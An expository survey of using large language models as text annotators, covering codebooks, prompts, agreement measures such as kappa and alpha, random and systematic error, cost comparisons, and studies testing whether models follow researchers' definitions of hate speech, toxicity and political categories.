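# Language Models as Annotators: Cheap Substitutes for Human Labels and the Values They Bring

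## What machine labelling is and how labels are judged

Machine labelling means using a large language model to sort texts into categories. A large language model is a program, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that has learned from huge amounts of text to respond to written instructions. Political scientists use these models to mark speeches as partisan, platforms use them to mark posts as hateful, and AI developers use them to mark a chatbot's answers as harmful. People used to do this work, either as trained assistants in universities or as crowd workers paid a small sum per item. Using a model costs far less, and its labels often match people's labels about as closely as people's labels match one another.

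Most of the vocabulary comes from content analysis, an older method of turning texts into data. An annotator is the person or program that assigns labels. An annotator model is a language model used as an annotator, and a machine label is a label it assigns. Human reference labels are labels assigned by people, which a team uses to check the machine labels. Many papers call them the "gold standard", which is too strong because people also make mistakes and disagree.

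### One post, from construct to estimate

Suppose a research team wants to know how much hateful speech a platform carries, and its collection includes the post "Send them all back, every last one." Hatefulness is the team's construct, the idea that the labels should capture. In ordinary speech, "hateful" can describe anything from slurs to bad temper. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) borrows a distinction from political science between the background concept, which is the whole range of meanings a word may have, and the systematized concept, which is the one meaning a researcher adopts for a study. The team's systematized concept of hateful speech is an attack on people for their race, religion, national origin, sex or disability.

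The next step is the codebook, which gives annotators written definitions and rules. It has to cover cases that the definition leaves open. Does immigration status count as national origin? Does a slur count when the writer quotes it to condemn it? What if the post names no target beyond "them"? The sample post's label depends on the first and last of these questions, and without a rule two careful readers could well label it differently.

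The team then turns the codebook into a prompt, the text that the model receives together with the post. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, used a template with seven parts: a role for the model, the topic, a description of the data, the definition of the category, the classification rules, the wording of the labels, and an instruction to reason step by step. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) also advises asking one question at a time and allowing only answers from a fixed set. Published prompts often give less detail, and a model that receives only the word "hateful" has to supply the definition itself. Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, examined 50 measurement tasks in 27 papers from leading journals. The researchers gave the concept only as a word or short phrase in 29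 of the tasks, and the prompt spelled out what to include and exclude in only four.

The prompt also determines whose judgment a label represents. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) prompts the model to predict how most human annotators would label a post, with 1 for hate speech and 0 for none. If the model were instead prompted to judge whether the post breaks the codebook's rules, its label for "Send them all back" might change from 1 to 0.

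The model returns text, which may be a bare "1", a paragraph that ends in a verdict, or a refusal to deal with the post at all. Another program has to turn this text into a label, and only four of the 27 papers that Desai and colleagues examined reported how theirs did so. To handle refusals, one paper discarded texts that set off the model's content filter, and another repeated the question until the model returned a number. Discarding texts could seriously bias a study of hateful speech, because the most hateful posts may be the most likely to set off the filter, and dropping them would make the platform look less hateful than it is.

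The team stores each label as a 1 or a 0 in a column, which doesn't show the reasoning or any doubt behind the label. The team then uses that column to compute a downstream estimate, which is any number that depends on the labels, such as the share of hateful posts, the gap between two platforms, or a regression coefficient.

### Measuring, training and scoring

The platform study uses labels to measure something in a collection of texts, as a means to a finding about the world. *Unifying Models of Intergroup Hostility in Online Discourse* (2026) is a real example. It used a language model to mark six mechanisms of hostility in posts, at a scale that human readers could not match.

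People can also use labels to train another model, such as a small classifier that filters posts or a chatbot that learns which of two answers is better. The trained model can then pick up the errors in the labels. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compared hate speech classifiers for TikTok comments trained on human labels with ones trained on machine labels. The annotator model marked comments about border control as hateful too often, and the classifiers trained on its labels did the same. The topic's share of their false alarms was four to five times its share of the test comments, compared with 2.4 times for the classifier trained on human labels. This barely changed the overall scores because only about 11 test comments concerned border control.

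In the remaining use, a language model scores the output of other AI systems, and researchers call it a judge. The safety benchmark AILuminate, for instance, sends hazardous requests to chatbots and uses judges to decide whether the answers are unsafe. A biased judge can change which system looks safer. Scoring and training overlap in practice, since developers use such scores to train the next model.

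### Accuracy, misses and false alarms

To check its labels, a team has people label a sample of the same posts and counts how the two sets match. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) reports such a comparison for an open model called Zephyr, on tweets of which 43% were hateful by the human reference labels. Scaled to 1,000 tweets, its results look like this:

| | Model: hateful | Model: not hateful | Total |
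|---|---|---|---|
| People: hateful | 294 | 136 | 430 |
| People: not hateful | 136 | 434 | 570 |
| Total | 430 | 570 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all labels that match the human ones, (294 + 434) / 1,000, or 72.8%. The miss rate is the share of hateful tweets that the model failed to mark, 136 / 430, or 31.6%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless tweets that it wrongly marked, 136 / 570, or 23.9%. Prevalence is the share of tweets that are hateful, which is 43% by both the model's labels and the human ones. The two prevalence figures match because the model made the same number of errors in each direction, so a team that looked only at prevalence would miss that the model got more than a quarter of the tweets wrong.

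(Many papers report recall, which is one minus the miss rate, and precision, the share of marked items that truly belong to the category. F1 is a kind of average of the two. In this table all three come to 68.4%.)

That balance would not hold in a collection with a different share of hateful posts. If the same two rates applied to 1,000 posts of which only 50 were hateful, the model would find 34, miss 16 and raise 227 false alarms. It would put prevalence at 26%, when the true figure is 5%. Its accuracy would still rise slightly, to 75.7%, but an annotator that never marked anything as hateful would reach 95%. Accuracy therefore means little without the prevalence in the sample, which may differ from that in the full collection. *Unifying Models of Intergroup Hostility in Online Discourse* deliberately sought out positive cases for its test set, which contains 262 among 600, and so does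 not use the set to estimate how common hostility is.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two annotators who labelled at random would still agree some of the time, and more often when one category dominates. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) gives the example of a category that covers 95% of items. Annotators who chose that category at random 95% of the time would be expected to agree on 90.5% of items, so an observed agreement of 90% is worse than chance.

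Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It divides the agreement achieved beyond chance by the agreement that was possible beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

In the Zephyr table, the observed agreement is 0.728. The people and the model each labelled 43% of the tweets "hateful". If their choices were unrelated, both would choose "hateful" for 0.43 × 0.43 = 0.185 of the tweets and "not hateful" for 0.57 × 0.57 = 0.325, for an expected agreement of 0.510. Kappa is then (0.728 − 0.510) / (1 − 0.510), or about 0.445, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the collection with 50 hateful posts, where accuracy went up, kappa would fall to about 0.15.

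Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can handle any number of annotators, missing labels and ordered scales. For the Zephyr table it gives 0.445, the same as kappa, because people and model used the two labels equally often. When they do not, the two measures differ, since kappa estimates chance from how often each annotator uses each label and alpha estimates it from all the labels pooled.

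Both can be low even when raw agreement is high. Nakamura and colleagues had three people apply the same codebooks to texts from 14 political science studies. They agreed 90% of the time on whether a text concerned commercial issues, a rare category, but alpha was only 0.372. On fiscal policy they agreed 88% of the time, with an alpha of 0.734. When a sample of 100 texts has few positive cases, changing a single label can shift alpha substantially. Content analysts commonly look for an alpha of 0.8 and accept 0.667 for tentative conclusions, but James (2026) points out in *Counting on Consensus* that no such threshold is generally accepted.

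Low agreement may also result from an unclear codebook. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote one codebook with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, agreement among the same three people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64.

High agreement does not make the labels right. Artstein and Poesio note that two observers "may well share the same prejudice". Pita (2026), in *Correct codes for the wrong reasons?*, cites an experiment in which ChatGPT and human raters judged romantic attraction from transcripts of speed dates. Their scores correlated at 0.21 to 0.35 with each other, but at only about 0.12 with whether the couple exchanged contact details. Both mistook negative words for rejection. Hate speech labels have no comparable outcome to check against. *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (2024) concludes that a model may come to match its human reference labels more closely without getting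 closer to the truth.

### Random and systematic error

Suppose the team runs "Send them all back" through the model ten times and gets six 1s and four 0s. This is random error, which has no pattern and shows up as poor reliability. Taking the majority over more runs reduces it. Now suppose the model marks every post in favour of stricter immigration rules as hateful on all ten runs, although the codebook exempts arguments about policy. This error is systematic. It follows from something in the text, so it recurs on every run, and labelling a million more posts makes the wrong estimate look more precise. Chehbouni and colleagues treat such errors as a problem of validity, which is whether the scores reflect the concept at all.

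Random error also does harm. A labeller that mislabels one post in ten, regardless of content, would miss 5 of the 50 hateful posts in the collection described above and wrongly label 95 others as hateful.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) compared sources of error in safety scores for 141 chatbot answers from AILuminate. The choice among three judge models accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average safety score, while noise between repeated runs accounted for less than 0.5%. A team that reran one judge many times would have seen stable scores and missed most of the uncertainty.

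A value bias is a consistent lean in the labels that reflects moral, political or cultural preferences and not the codebook. It is systematic because it depends on what a post says or whom it concerns. But a systematic error need not be a value bias. A model that overlooks misspelled slurs, for example, errs systematically with no politics involved. Some cases are hard to classify. Pita describes a study by Ashwin and colleagues in which four models coded 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts. For ten of the nineteen codes, the errors varied systematically with who was speaking. The study did not establish the cause, but Ashwin and colleagues suspected that the training data contained too little about these populations.

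### The values of human annotators

Human labels also carry values, so finding values in machine labels does not decisively count against them. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (Giorgi, Cima and colleagues, 2024) analysed 135,556 labels that 8,472 crowd workers had given to posts from Twitter, Reddit and YouTube. For each pairing of an annotator's trait with a target's trait, it compared annotators who had the annotator trait with everyone else on the same posts. The two groups differed significantly in 900 of 1,950 pairings. Teenagers and young adults tended to mark fewer posts as hateful than other annotators did, while middle-aged and older people tended to mark more. Some groups disagreed often even though neither was more inclined to label posts as hateful, so low agreement alone does not prove bias.

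The same researchers had a language model relabel the posts while posing as each annotator in turn, with that person's age, religion, ideology and other traits in the prompt. Only 65 of the 1,950 pairings now differed. Giorgi and colleagues favour the explanation that the personas hardly affected the labels, which is more likely than the model being the fairer annotator. The method compares groups only with one another, not with a correct answer, so a model that gave the same slanted label under every persona would show no differences.

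Human and machine labels both carry values, so it matters which values they are and whether anyone can see them. A team can ask its annotators about their politics and religion, as was done for this dataset, and recruit different people if the group is lopsided. Desai and colleagues argue that a model's reading of a vague concept belongs to no identifiable person or school of thought. It also matters how many labels one annotator's leanings affect. Each crowd worker labelled about 17 posts, roughly one label in eight thousand, so one person's leanings could have little effect on the whole dataset, although a pool of similar people can still lean the same way. When one model labels the entire collection, its leanings affect every label where they apply. Adding a second model helps only if it leans differently.

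## Cost savings and agreement with human coders

### A budget for 100,000 posts

Suppose the team studying hateful speech has collected 100,000 posts and wants three people to label each one. If a coder needs a minute per post and earns $20 an hour, labeling each post three times costs $1. The whole collection then costs $100,000 and takes 5,000 hours, or almost ten months of full-time work for three people. A minute per post is realistic, if a little slow for short posts. Nakamura and colleagues' crowd workers took a median of 12.8 minutes to label 20 texts and answer a few questions about themselves, which is under 40 seconds a text.

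AI companies charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word, and charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads. If each request holds 1,000 tokens, most of them codebook, the model reads 100 million tokens in all. The discounted prices that the AI company Anthropic lists for repeated text imply full prices of $8 per million tokens read for Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models on sale, and $2 for the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5.5. The table below assumes that tokens written cost five times as much as tokens read, which is the ratio on Anthropic's rate card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1. A bare label takes about 10 tokens, and a label with a paragraph of reasoning takes about 300.

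| Annotator | Cost per post | Cost of 100,000 posts |
|---|---|---|
| Three human coders | $1.00 | $100,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, bare label | $0.0021 | $210 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, with reasoning | $0.005 | $500 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, bare label | $0.0084 | $840 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, with reasoning | $0.02 | $2,000 |

The actual cost could be lower. Anthropic's rate card lists half price for jobs that can wait in a queue. For these two models, the company also cuts the price of reading repeated text by at least 95%, which would reduce the cost of including a codebook at the start of every request.

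The team still has to check the labels against human ones. If three coders label a sample of 1,000 of the 100,000 posts, the check costs $1,000. Sonnet 5.5 can label the whole collection for less than that, with or without reasoning, and so can Fable 5.2 if it outputs only labels.

### Costs that the price list leaves out

Writing the codebook might take 40 hours at $50 an hour, or $2,000. Three pilot rounds of 200 posts each, in which the coders try out the codebook, add $600. Labelling the collection three times with different prompts costs $630 at Sonnet's price for bare labels. If an expert then spends three minutes on each of 1,000 posts where the runs disagree, that adds 50 hours, or $2,500. With the $1,000 check, the project comes to $6,730, and the model accounts for less than a tenth of it. With Fable 5.2 and written reasoning, the total would be $12,100.

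A team of human coders also needs a codebook, pilot rounds and an expert to rule on hard posts, which would bring its total to about $105,000. So the model saves roughly 90% of the cost. That is still a great deal, but it is less than the 99.8% that a comparison of bare labels suggests. The saving also depends on the size of the collection. For 2,000 posts, three coders would cost $2,000, and a check of 1,000 posts would use up half of that before the model had labelled anything. (How many human labels a machine label is worth is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

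Even a modest collection can require extensive expert work. When Nakamura and colleagues analysed 4,525 passages about climate change from United Nations speeches, one of them first read the scholarly literature on "securitization" (here, framing climate change as a security threat) and wrote the codebook from it. Three people then each labelled 200 passages, and the one who had read the literature reviewed every passage that had caused disagreement or doubt. They still judged 24 of the 200 to be ambiguous.

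Repeated runs of the same model may also waste money. Nakamura and colleagues ran seven open models ten times each, with some randomness in the output, to see whether unstable labels would identify difficult texts. This worked for GPT-OSS-20B, whose label changed at least once on 41% of the texts that divided human coders and on 11% of the others. Gemma 3 27B changed its label on only 2% of the divisive texts and 1% of the rest, so rerunning it would have found almost none of the difficult ones. Finding difficult texts may therefore require paying to run several different models.

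### The first comparisons, in 2023

Much of the early enthusiasm came from *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023). The researchers took 6,183 tweets and news articles, mostly about how platforms moderate content, and gave the same written instructions to political science students they had trained, workers on the crowd platform Mechanical Turk, and ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo). The tasks included deciding whether a tweet was relevant to content moderation, what stance it took on a US internet law, and whether it framed moderation as a problem or a solution.

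On average, ChatGPT matched the students' labels about 25 percentage points more often than the crowd workers did. Each of its labels cost less than a third of a cent, roughly a thirtieth of the price of a crowd label. Crowd labels cost about 9 cents each, so three would cost about 27 cents, much less than the dollar per post assumed above.

This study measured accuracy as agreement with the trained students, so ChatGPT could not have outscored them. It also used only texts on which two students had agreed, which removed many of the hardest cases. The study does show that a cheap model beat crowd workers who had passed the platform's quality filters. The result may reflect the quality of the crowd work as much as that of the model, since two crowd workers gave the same label only 56% of the time, compared with 79% for two students.

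Two runs of ChatGPT gave the same label 91% of the time, and 97% with the randomness turned down, so its random error was low. But on a new sample of tweets from January 2023, it got only 59% right on the yes-or-no question of relevance. It tended to misclassify tweets about the suspension of particular users, which Gilardi and colleagues attributed to a lack of examples in the prompt.

In the same year, researchers began to use GPT-4 to produce moral labels in large quantities. *Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* (Pan et al., 2023) introduced MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that tests whether AI agents deceive, harm others or seek power while they play text adventure games. Its 134 games contain more than half a million scenes. Pan and colleagues used language models to label the scenes and reported that the models did this better than human annotators. Hiring three people to label each scene,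 at a combined $1 a scene, would have cost over $500,000.

The other large set is ValuePrism, which Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) describe in *Value Kaleidoscope*. They gave GPT-4 31,000 situations that people had typed into an online demo, such as telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings. For each one, GPT-4 listed the values, rights and duties at stake and labelled each as supporting the action, opposing it, or possibly either. Honesty, for example, opposes the lie, while the friend's well-being supports it. The full set of 218,000 entries cost $1,043.80. Three crowd workers then checked the entries for a tenth of the situations, which cost $4,680, or about 45 times as much per situation as the labelling.

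The three workers unanimously approved 91% of the entries they saw and 87% of the labels for support or opposition. Individual workers approved 97% of entries, so chance alone would produce high agreement, and kappa was only 0.04 for the entries and 0.12 for the labels. The check shows that people found few faults in the data, but not that they would have agreed on which entries were faulty.

The results also depended on the question asked. The crowd workers only had to judge whether a value could be relevant to someone, and they suggested a missing value 0.35% of the time. In a second study, which cost another $3,562.95, Sorensen and colleagues asked about 600 people from varied backgrounds whether they themselves agreed with the entries. These participants agreed 81% of the time and reported a missing perspective 30% of the time, although many did not say what it was.

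That second study found no reliable differences between political, religious or other groups in how often they agreed with entries overall. But opposite reactions to particular entries can cancel out in such an average. For example, 11 of 14 liberals and none of 3 conservatives agreed with an entry proposing that redistributing rich people's land might lead to more efficient use of it. Another entry suggested that giving people things for free may undermine personal responsibility, and 8 of 9 conservatives and 4 of 16 liberals agreed with it. With 683 entries and so few raters for each, chance alone would produce some gaps like these, so they may not reflect real differences between the groups.

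### Fourteen political science studies

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now old, so Nakamura and colleagues tested newer models. They asked whether a model agrees with people about as well as people agree with one another, rather than treating one group's labels as correct, which makes it impossible to tell a model's error from a human one.

Thirteen of their 14 studies came from three leading political science journals. They added the fourteenth, on climate change as a security threat, as a hard case because the models' training data probably contained little about the concept. They took one yes-or-no category and 100 random texts from each study. The categories included negative campaigning in messages from a laboratory election and emotive rhetoric in the British House of Commons. The 13 models ranged from Mistral 7B, released in May 2024, to GPT-5.5, released in April 2026. Three doctoral students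 in political science labelled the same texts with the same codebooks, without conferring.

Agreement among the three people varied widely. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.87 for negative campaigning and −0.02 for emotive rhetoric, which is no better than chance. The researchers therefore split the studies at an alpha of 0.4 into two groups of seven.

| | People with one another | Models with people, except Mistral 7B |
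|---|---|---|
| Seven studies with higher human agreement | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| Seven studies with lower human agreement | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

The best models thus agreed with people as well as people agreed with one another, and only Mistral 7B, the oldest, did clearly worse on both groups of categories. Some of the others fell well short on the clearer categories (0.47 against 0.61). On the less clear ones, the models agreed with the people slightly more than the people agreed with one another. This may be because models tend to give the most common reading, whereas each person has their own habits. Agreement rose by about 0.08 when Nakamura and colleagues compared the models with the majority vote of the three people.

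The models matched people less often on texts that people disagreed about among themselves. The three people split on 395 of the 1,400 texts. The researchers compared each model with each person in turn, separating the texts where the other two people agreed from those where they differed. In the studies with higher human agreement, the models matched the person on 89% of the texts where the other two agreed and 66% of those where they differed. In the remaining studies, the figures were 81% and 65%. When two people differ on a yes-or-no question, the third person's answer is always the majority answer, so the models matched the human majority on about two thirds of the texts where the other two differed.

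The models also disagreed more with one another on those texts. The researchers measured this with Gini impurity, which for a yes-or-no label is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that answer yes. It ranges from 0 when all the models agree to 0.5 when they divide evenly. If 2 of the 13 models differ from the rest, the text scores 0.26. In the studies with higher human agreement, the average was 0.075 for texts on which the human coders were unanimous and 0.250 for texts on which they split. In the other studies, the averages were 0.085 and 0.239.

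Some of these texts were understandably hard to code. In one UN speech, a representative of the Maldives describes climate change as a threat to the survival of the country's people but never mentions conflict or the Security Council, so it is unclear whether the speech frames climate change as a security threat. In a parliamentary speech, a minister praises a colleague's distinguished record of campaigning for her local hospital, which could be emotive rhetoric or ordinary courtesy.

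Experts often disagreed about such cases too. Five specialists with doctorates labelled 20 texts each from two of the studies. On the texts where the models mostly agreed, the specialists agreed with one another 93% of the time. On the texts where the models disagreed, the specialists agreed 60% of the time, as did the three doctoral students.

Nakamura and colleagues also recruited 165 crowd workers in the United States and gave each of them 20 texts from a single study, half chosen because the models had agreed on them and half because the models had disagreed. The crowd workers' average alpha with the three doctoral students was 0.199, while the models' was 0.329 on the same texts. Both figures are low partly because the sample contained so many difficult texts. The models agreed with the students more than the crowd workers did in 11 of the 14 studies. On texts about gun control, both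 the crowd workers and the models did worse than chance. Crowd workers who had more education or followed the news more closely were not reliably better once the researchers controlled for which study each had worked on.

This supports the finding of Gilardi and colleagues that models outperform crowd workers, without assuming that the students' labels were correct. It also suggests that many of the apparent model errors in earlier comparisons came from unclear texts or codebooks. The section on validation discusses whether human labels should take precedence in such cases.

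### How far the agreement reaches

The three doctoral students also wrote the study, so they knew what they hoped to find. They had training in political science but none in these tasks. They did no pilot coding and did not meet to settle differences, because discussion would have given them information that the models lacked. This makes the comparison a fair test of who can follow written instructions, but a research team usually has to choose between a model and assistants who have practised together. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that such assistants would probably agree with each other more than the students did, and a model that matched the students might not match those assistants.

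There is some evidence that the students were reasonable coders. In the three studies where their labels could be compared with those of the original researchers' coders, the students disagreed with those coders no more than with one another. The specialists' results also support this. But matching human coders' agreement is sometimes a low standard for a model. On emotive rhetoric, three people agreed no better than chance, so a model that did only as well would not have measured anything.

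Another concern is that GPT-5.5, one of the 13 models under test, helped to draft the codebooks from the published articles. The researchers checked its drafts against the articles, but instructions phrased by one language model may be easier for others to follow. They therefore repeated the comparison on three more studies, using codebooks that other researchers had written. In the first, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached an alpha of about 0.44 with the original human coders, who had averaged 0.45 with one another. In the second, on nostalgia in party politics, GPT-5.5 reached 0.54 and Gemma 3 27B 0.57, against 0.56 for the original coders. In the third, which had 12 categories of political violence in Pakistan, the two strongest models agreed with the original labels at 0.64 and 0.67, well above the three students' 0.46. These results largely answer the concern for strong models, though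 weaker models did not always do as well.

Language and subject matter may be a more serious limit. The study's example texts are in English, a few of them translated from other languages. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar, 2026) tested 17 models on 5,000 social media comments in Bangla, which has far less online text to learn from. Three graduate students had sorted the comments into five kinds of hateful content, such as harassment, violence and propaganda, and a sixth category for comments that were not hateful. The models often did badly. GPT-4o Mini, for example, scored an F1 of 42.4% in one of the main tests.

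Each prompt also gave the model an identity, such as "female" or "politician", which greatly affected some models' labels. GPT-3.5 Turbo labeled 31% of comments differently depending on whether the prompt described it as a journalist or as not a journalist. Qwen 2.5, a much smaller model, changed fewer than 1% of its labels when the prompt switched from "female" to "not female". The models' explanations did not reveal whether their labels were correct. Most of the explanations were very similar to the reasons human annotators had written, even when the label was wrong, although Hasan and colleagues note that their similarity measures tend to give high scores to everything.

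Hasan and colleagues conclude that none of the 17 models qualifies as a "human-like" annotator. Their standard was very demanding. Among other things, it required a kappa of at least 0.85 with the human labels, and the three political science students exceeded a comparable level with one another on only one of their 14 categories. The labels also overlapped. For example, one comment demands that a man called Papon be beaten with shoes. The correct label was "violence", but "offensive" and "harmful" were also options and would have been reasonable. Accuracy improved when the researchers cut the number of labels step by step from six to two, and dropping "offensive" helped most.

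The models are also out of date. They include GPT-3.5 Turbo, o1, and Gemini 1.5 and 2.0, all much weaker than the best models of late 2026, which may well do better in Bangla. The study is therefore poor evidence of what current models can do, but it does help show that good results on English political texts do not carry over automatically. This fits the errors that an earlier study found in model annotations of interviews with Rohingya refugees. A team working in Bangla would need to budget for its own check by human annotators who know the language and its politics.

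Even in English, a strong model can agree with people about as often as they agree with each other and still lean consistently one way on particular topics. Suppose a person labels 1,000 posts and marks 200 as hateful, including 20 of the 100 posts about immigration. A second person disagrees on 100 of the 1,000 posts, 50 in each direction, spread evenly across topics. A model also disagrees with the first person on 100 posts, 50 in each direction, but 40 of its 50 extra "hateful" labels are on posts about immigration, and all 50 of its extra "not hateful" labels are on posts about other topics.

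| | First person | Second person | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with first person | – | 90% | 90% |
| Kappa with first person | – | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Posts marked hateful, all topics | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Posts marked hateful, immigration | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Posts marked hateful, other topics | 20% | 20% | 16% |

The model does as well as the second person on every overall measure. But researchers who used its labels would conclude that posts about immigration are almost four times as likely to be hateful as other posts, when both people found no difference. People checking a small sample might well miss this bias. In a sample of 100 posts with 10 about immigration, it would add about four "hateful" labels, which a team could easily attribute to chance.

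## Whether a model applies the researcher's definition

A model that agrees with human annotators overall but labels three times as many immigration posts hateful as they do may be applying a different definition of hatefulness from the researcher's. Conceptual fidelity is how far labels capture the construct as the researcher defined it. Accuracy alone cannot establish it, because a model can give the right label without using the codebook. Researchers can tell the difference only on texts where following the codebook would lead to a different label than whatever else the model might rely on.

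### How a model can bypass the codebook

A model can label a text by the everyday meaning of the label's name instead of the researcher's definition. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) gives the example of the comment "you are awful at this". In a study of online games, it could count as toxic because it insults another player and disrupts the game. In a study of hate speech, it might not count because it doesn't target anyone's race, religion or other protected trait. If a model marks the comment as toxic in both studies, its label would be correct in the game study, but it may not have used that study's definition.

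A model can also choose a label based on particular words in the text instead of the researcher's definition. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding scheme for political events in which an activist's hunger strike is labeled "threaten" when it is announced, "protest" when it is carried out, and "yield" when it is ended. A model that reacted only to the words "hunger strike" would probably label all three "protest".

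Finally, a model may recognise the author or event and label the text from memory. Suppose a codebook asks annotators to infer a speaker's party from the text of a speech. A model that recognises a famous senator could name the right party even if nothing in the speech indicates it, so the label wouldn't measure the speech's content.

### Nine models and their own ideas of toxicity

*On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026), the source of the "awful at this" example, tested how much a model's own idea of a concept affects its labels. Nine models labelled texts from six datasets on toxicity, hate speech and offensive language. The texts came from Twitter, game chats, Fox News comments and web forums, and each dataset had its own definition.

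The researchers asked each model to describe in its own words what content counts as, say, toxic. They then measured how close this description was to the dataset's definition using sentence encoders, which are programs that turn texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. The score was the cosine similarity of the two lists (1 means that, as vectors, they point in the same direction), averaged over six encoders.

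Models whose descriptions were closer to a dataset's definition tended to label that dataset more accurately. The correlation across the 54 pairs of model and dataset was 0.74, but much of this arose because some datasets are easier than others. After removing the average differences between datasets, Casanova and colleagues found a partial correlation of 0.41 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.62), so closeness to the definition accounts for about a sixth of the remaining variation in accuracy. Memorised texts did not explain the result. When the researchers gave models the first 40% of a text and measured how well they reproduced the rest, better reproduction was not associated with more accurate labels.

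They also tested whether better prompts could correct a model's mistakes. The first prompt only named the task, and later ones added a definition, labelled examples or both. The later prompts corrected 34.8% of the initial errors, but only 20.8% of those in which the model had reported more than 90% confidence.

The 34.8% appears to include prompts that supplied another dataset's definition, so it does not isolate the effect of the right one. Other results in the paper allow a rough estimate of that effect. The right definition changed 11.3% of the labels and raised average accuracy from 80.3% to 82.0%. In a yes-or-no task, every changed label either corrects an error or creates one, so out of every 100 labels, the definition must have corrected about 6.5 and made about 4.8 wrong. It corrected about a third of the initial errors, but new errors offset most of that gain.

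Repeated prompting didn't solve the problem either. For a sample of errors from six of the models, the researchers gave the model examples, then the definition, then asked it to reconsider. After all three steps, the models had corrected 18.7% of the errors, and 8.5% of the errors made with high confidence.

The models responded to definitions, including wrong ones. When the researchers substituted a narrow definition of hate speech from another dataset, the share of texts the models marked was 7 to 12 percentage points too low. With broad definitions of toxicity, it was 9 to 13 points too high. On the Fox News comments, accuracy ranged from 61.6% to 78.4% depending on which wrong definition the prompt contained.

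The models' reported confidence barely changed, averaging 88.1% with the right definition and between 85.0% and 90.6% with the wrong ones. This isn't unreasonable, since a model has no information about which definition the researcher meant to supply. But it means a team can't treat high confidence as a sign that its prompt contains the right one.

Some of the apparent errors may come from the datasets. Accuracy was slightly higher with one borrowed definition of hate speech than with the right definitions (82.6% against 82.0%), which suggests that the human labels did not always follow the written definitions. If so, a model that applied the definition perfectly would have been marked wrong on texts where the labels departed from it.

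The nine models date from 2023 to 2025, so the correction rates may not hold for current ones. The similarity measure relies on each model's own description of toxicity, which may differ from whatever drives its labels. The correlation doesn't show that a closer description causes better labels, since some other difference between models could produce both.

Examples worked better than definitions on two tasks other than toxicity, recognising irony and separating opinion from fact. The definition raised average accuracy from 65.1% to 68.5%, while four labelled examples raised it to 78.8%.

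### Definitions against names and examples

A more direct test is to give the model a codebook in which a label's name and its definition lead to different answers. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) did this by shuffling the definitions among the names, so the definition of a riot might appear under "assassination". A model that applies the definitions should then label a report of a riot "assassination", while one that goes by the names would label it "riot".

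The researchers used three sets of political texts that Halterman and Keith prepared for *Codebook LLMs* (2024), an early framework for testing whether models follow real codebooks. For each set, they shuffled the definitions in ten ways and had Mistral 7B label 1,000 texts.

| Texts | Followed the moved definition | Kept the original label | Gave another label or no valid one |
|---|---|---|---|
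| US protest reports | 11% | 56% | 33% |
| Reports of political violence in Pakistan | 13% | 21% | 66% |
| Sentences from party manifestos | 3% | 30% | 67% |

Mistral 7B is a small, old model, but the larger Llama 3.3 70B also kept the original label more often than it followed the changed definition. In a smaller test of 200 texts per set, Llama followed the changed definitions for about a quarter of the protest and violence reports and none of the manifesto sentences.

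This is strong evidence that these models relied on more than the definitions, but a shuffled codebook is strange, and people would probably make mistakes too if "assassination" suddenly meant a riot. On two of the three sets, most of Mistral's answers matched neither the definition nor the original label, so confusion explains much of the result. The test also doesn't measure how well a model applies a slightly unusual definition of a familiar word, which researchers need much more often than a swap of two concepts. Mishra and colleagues tested only open models from 2023 and 2024.

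Fine-tuning, or training a model further on labelled texts, made the models more accurate with the normal codebook but did little to make them follow definitions. The researchers fine-tuned two small models on each of the three sets. After fine-tuning, the models given shuffled codebooks kept the original label more often in all six cases, by 5 to 29 percentage points. The rate at which they followed the moved definitions rose reliably in only one case, by 2 points.

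Labelled examples in the prompt had a similar effect. For each report of violence in Pakistan, the researchers added the 20 most similar human-labelled reports to the prompt. This raised Mistral's F1 from 0.548 to 0.774. But giving each report the most common label among those 20, without using a language model, achieved 93% of the gain. The model could therefore have improved largely by copying the labels of similar texts.

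When the researchers moved the definitions to new names but kept the old labels on the examples, Mistral almost never followed the definitions, and its F1 under the new codebook was about 0.02. After they relabelled the examples to match the new codebook, F1 rose to between 0.49 and 0.70, depending on the set of texts. If a team revises its codebook halfway through a project but leaves the old examples in the prompt, the model may therefore keep applying the old rule. This could happen, for example, if the hate speech team decides that immigration status counts as national origin.

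Definitions do affect how models label, though. In a study by He and colleagues, four small open models sorted political events into 15 types. Given only the type names, the models had an average F1 of 0.457. Short definitions raised it to 0.574, and a fuller codebook with worked examples and rules for confusing cases raised it to 0.633. The names were the same each time, so the gain must have come from the added guidance.

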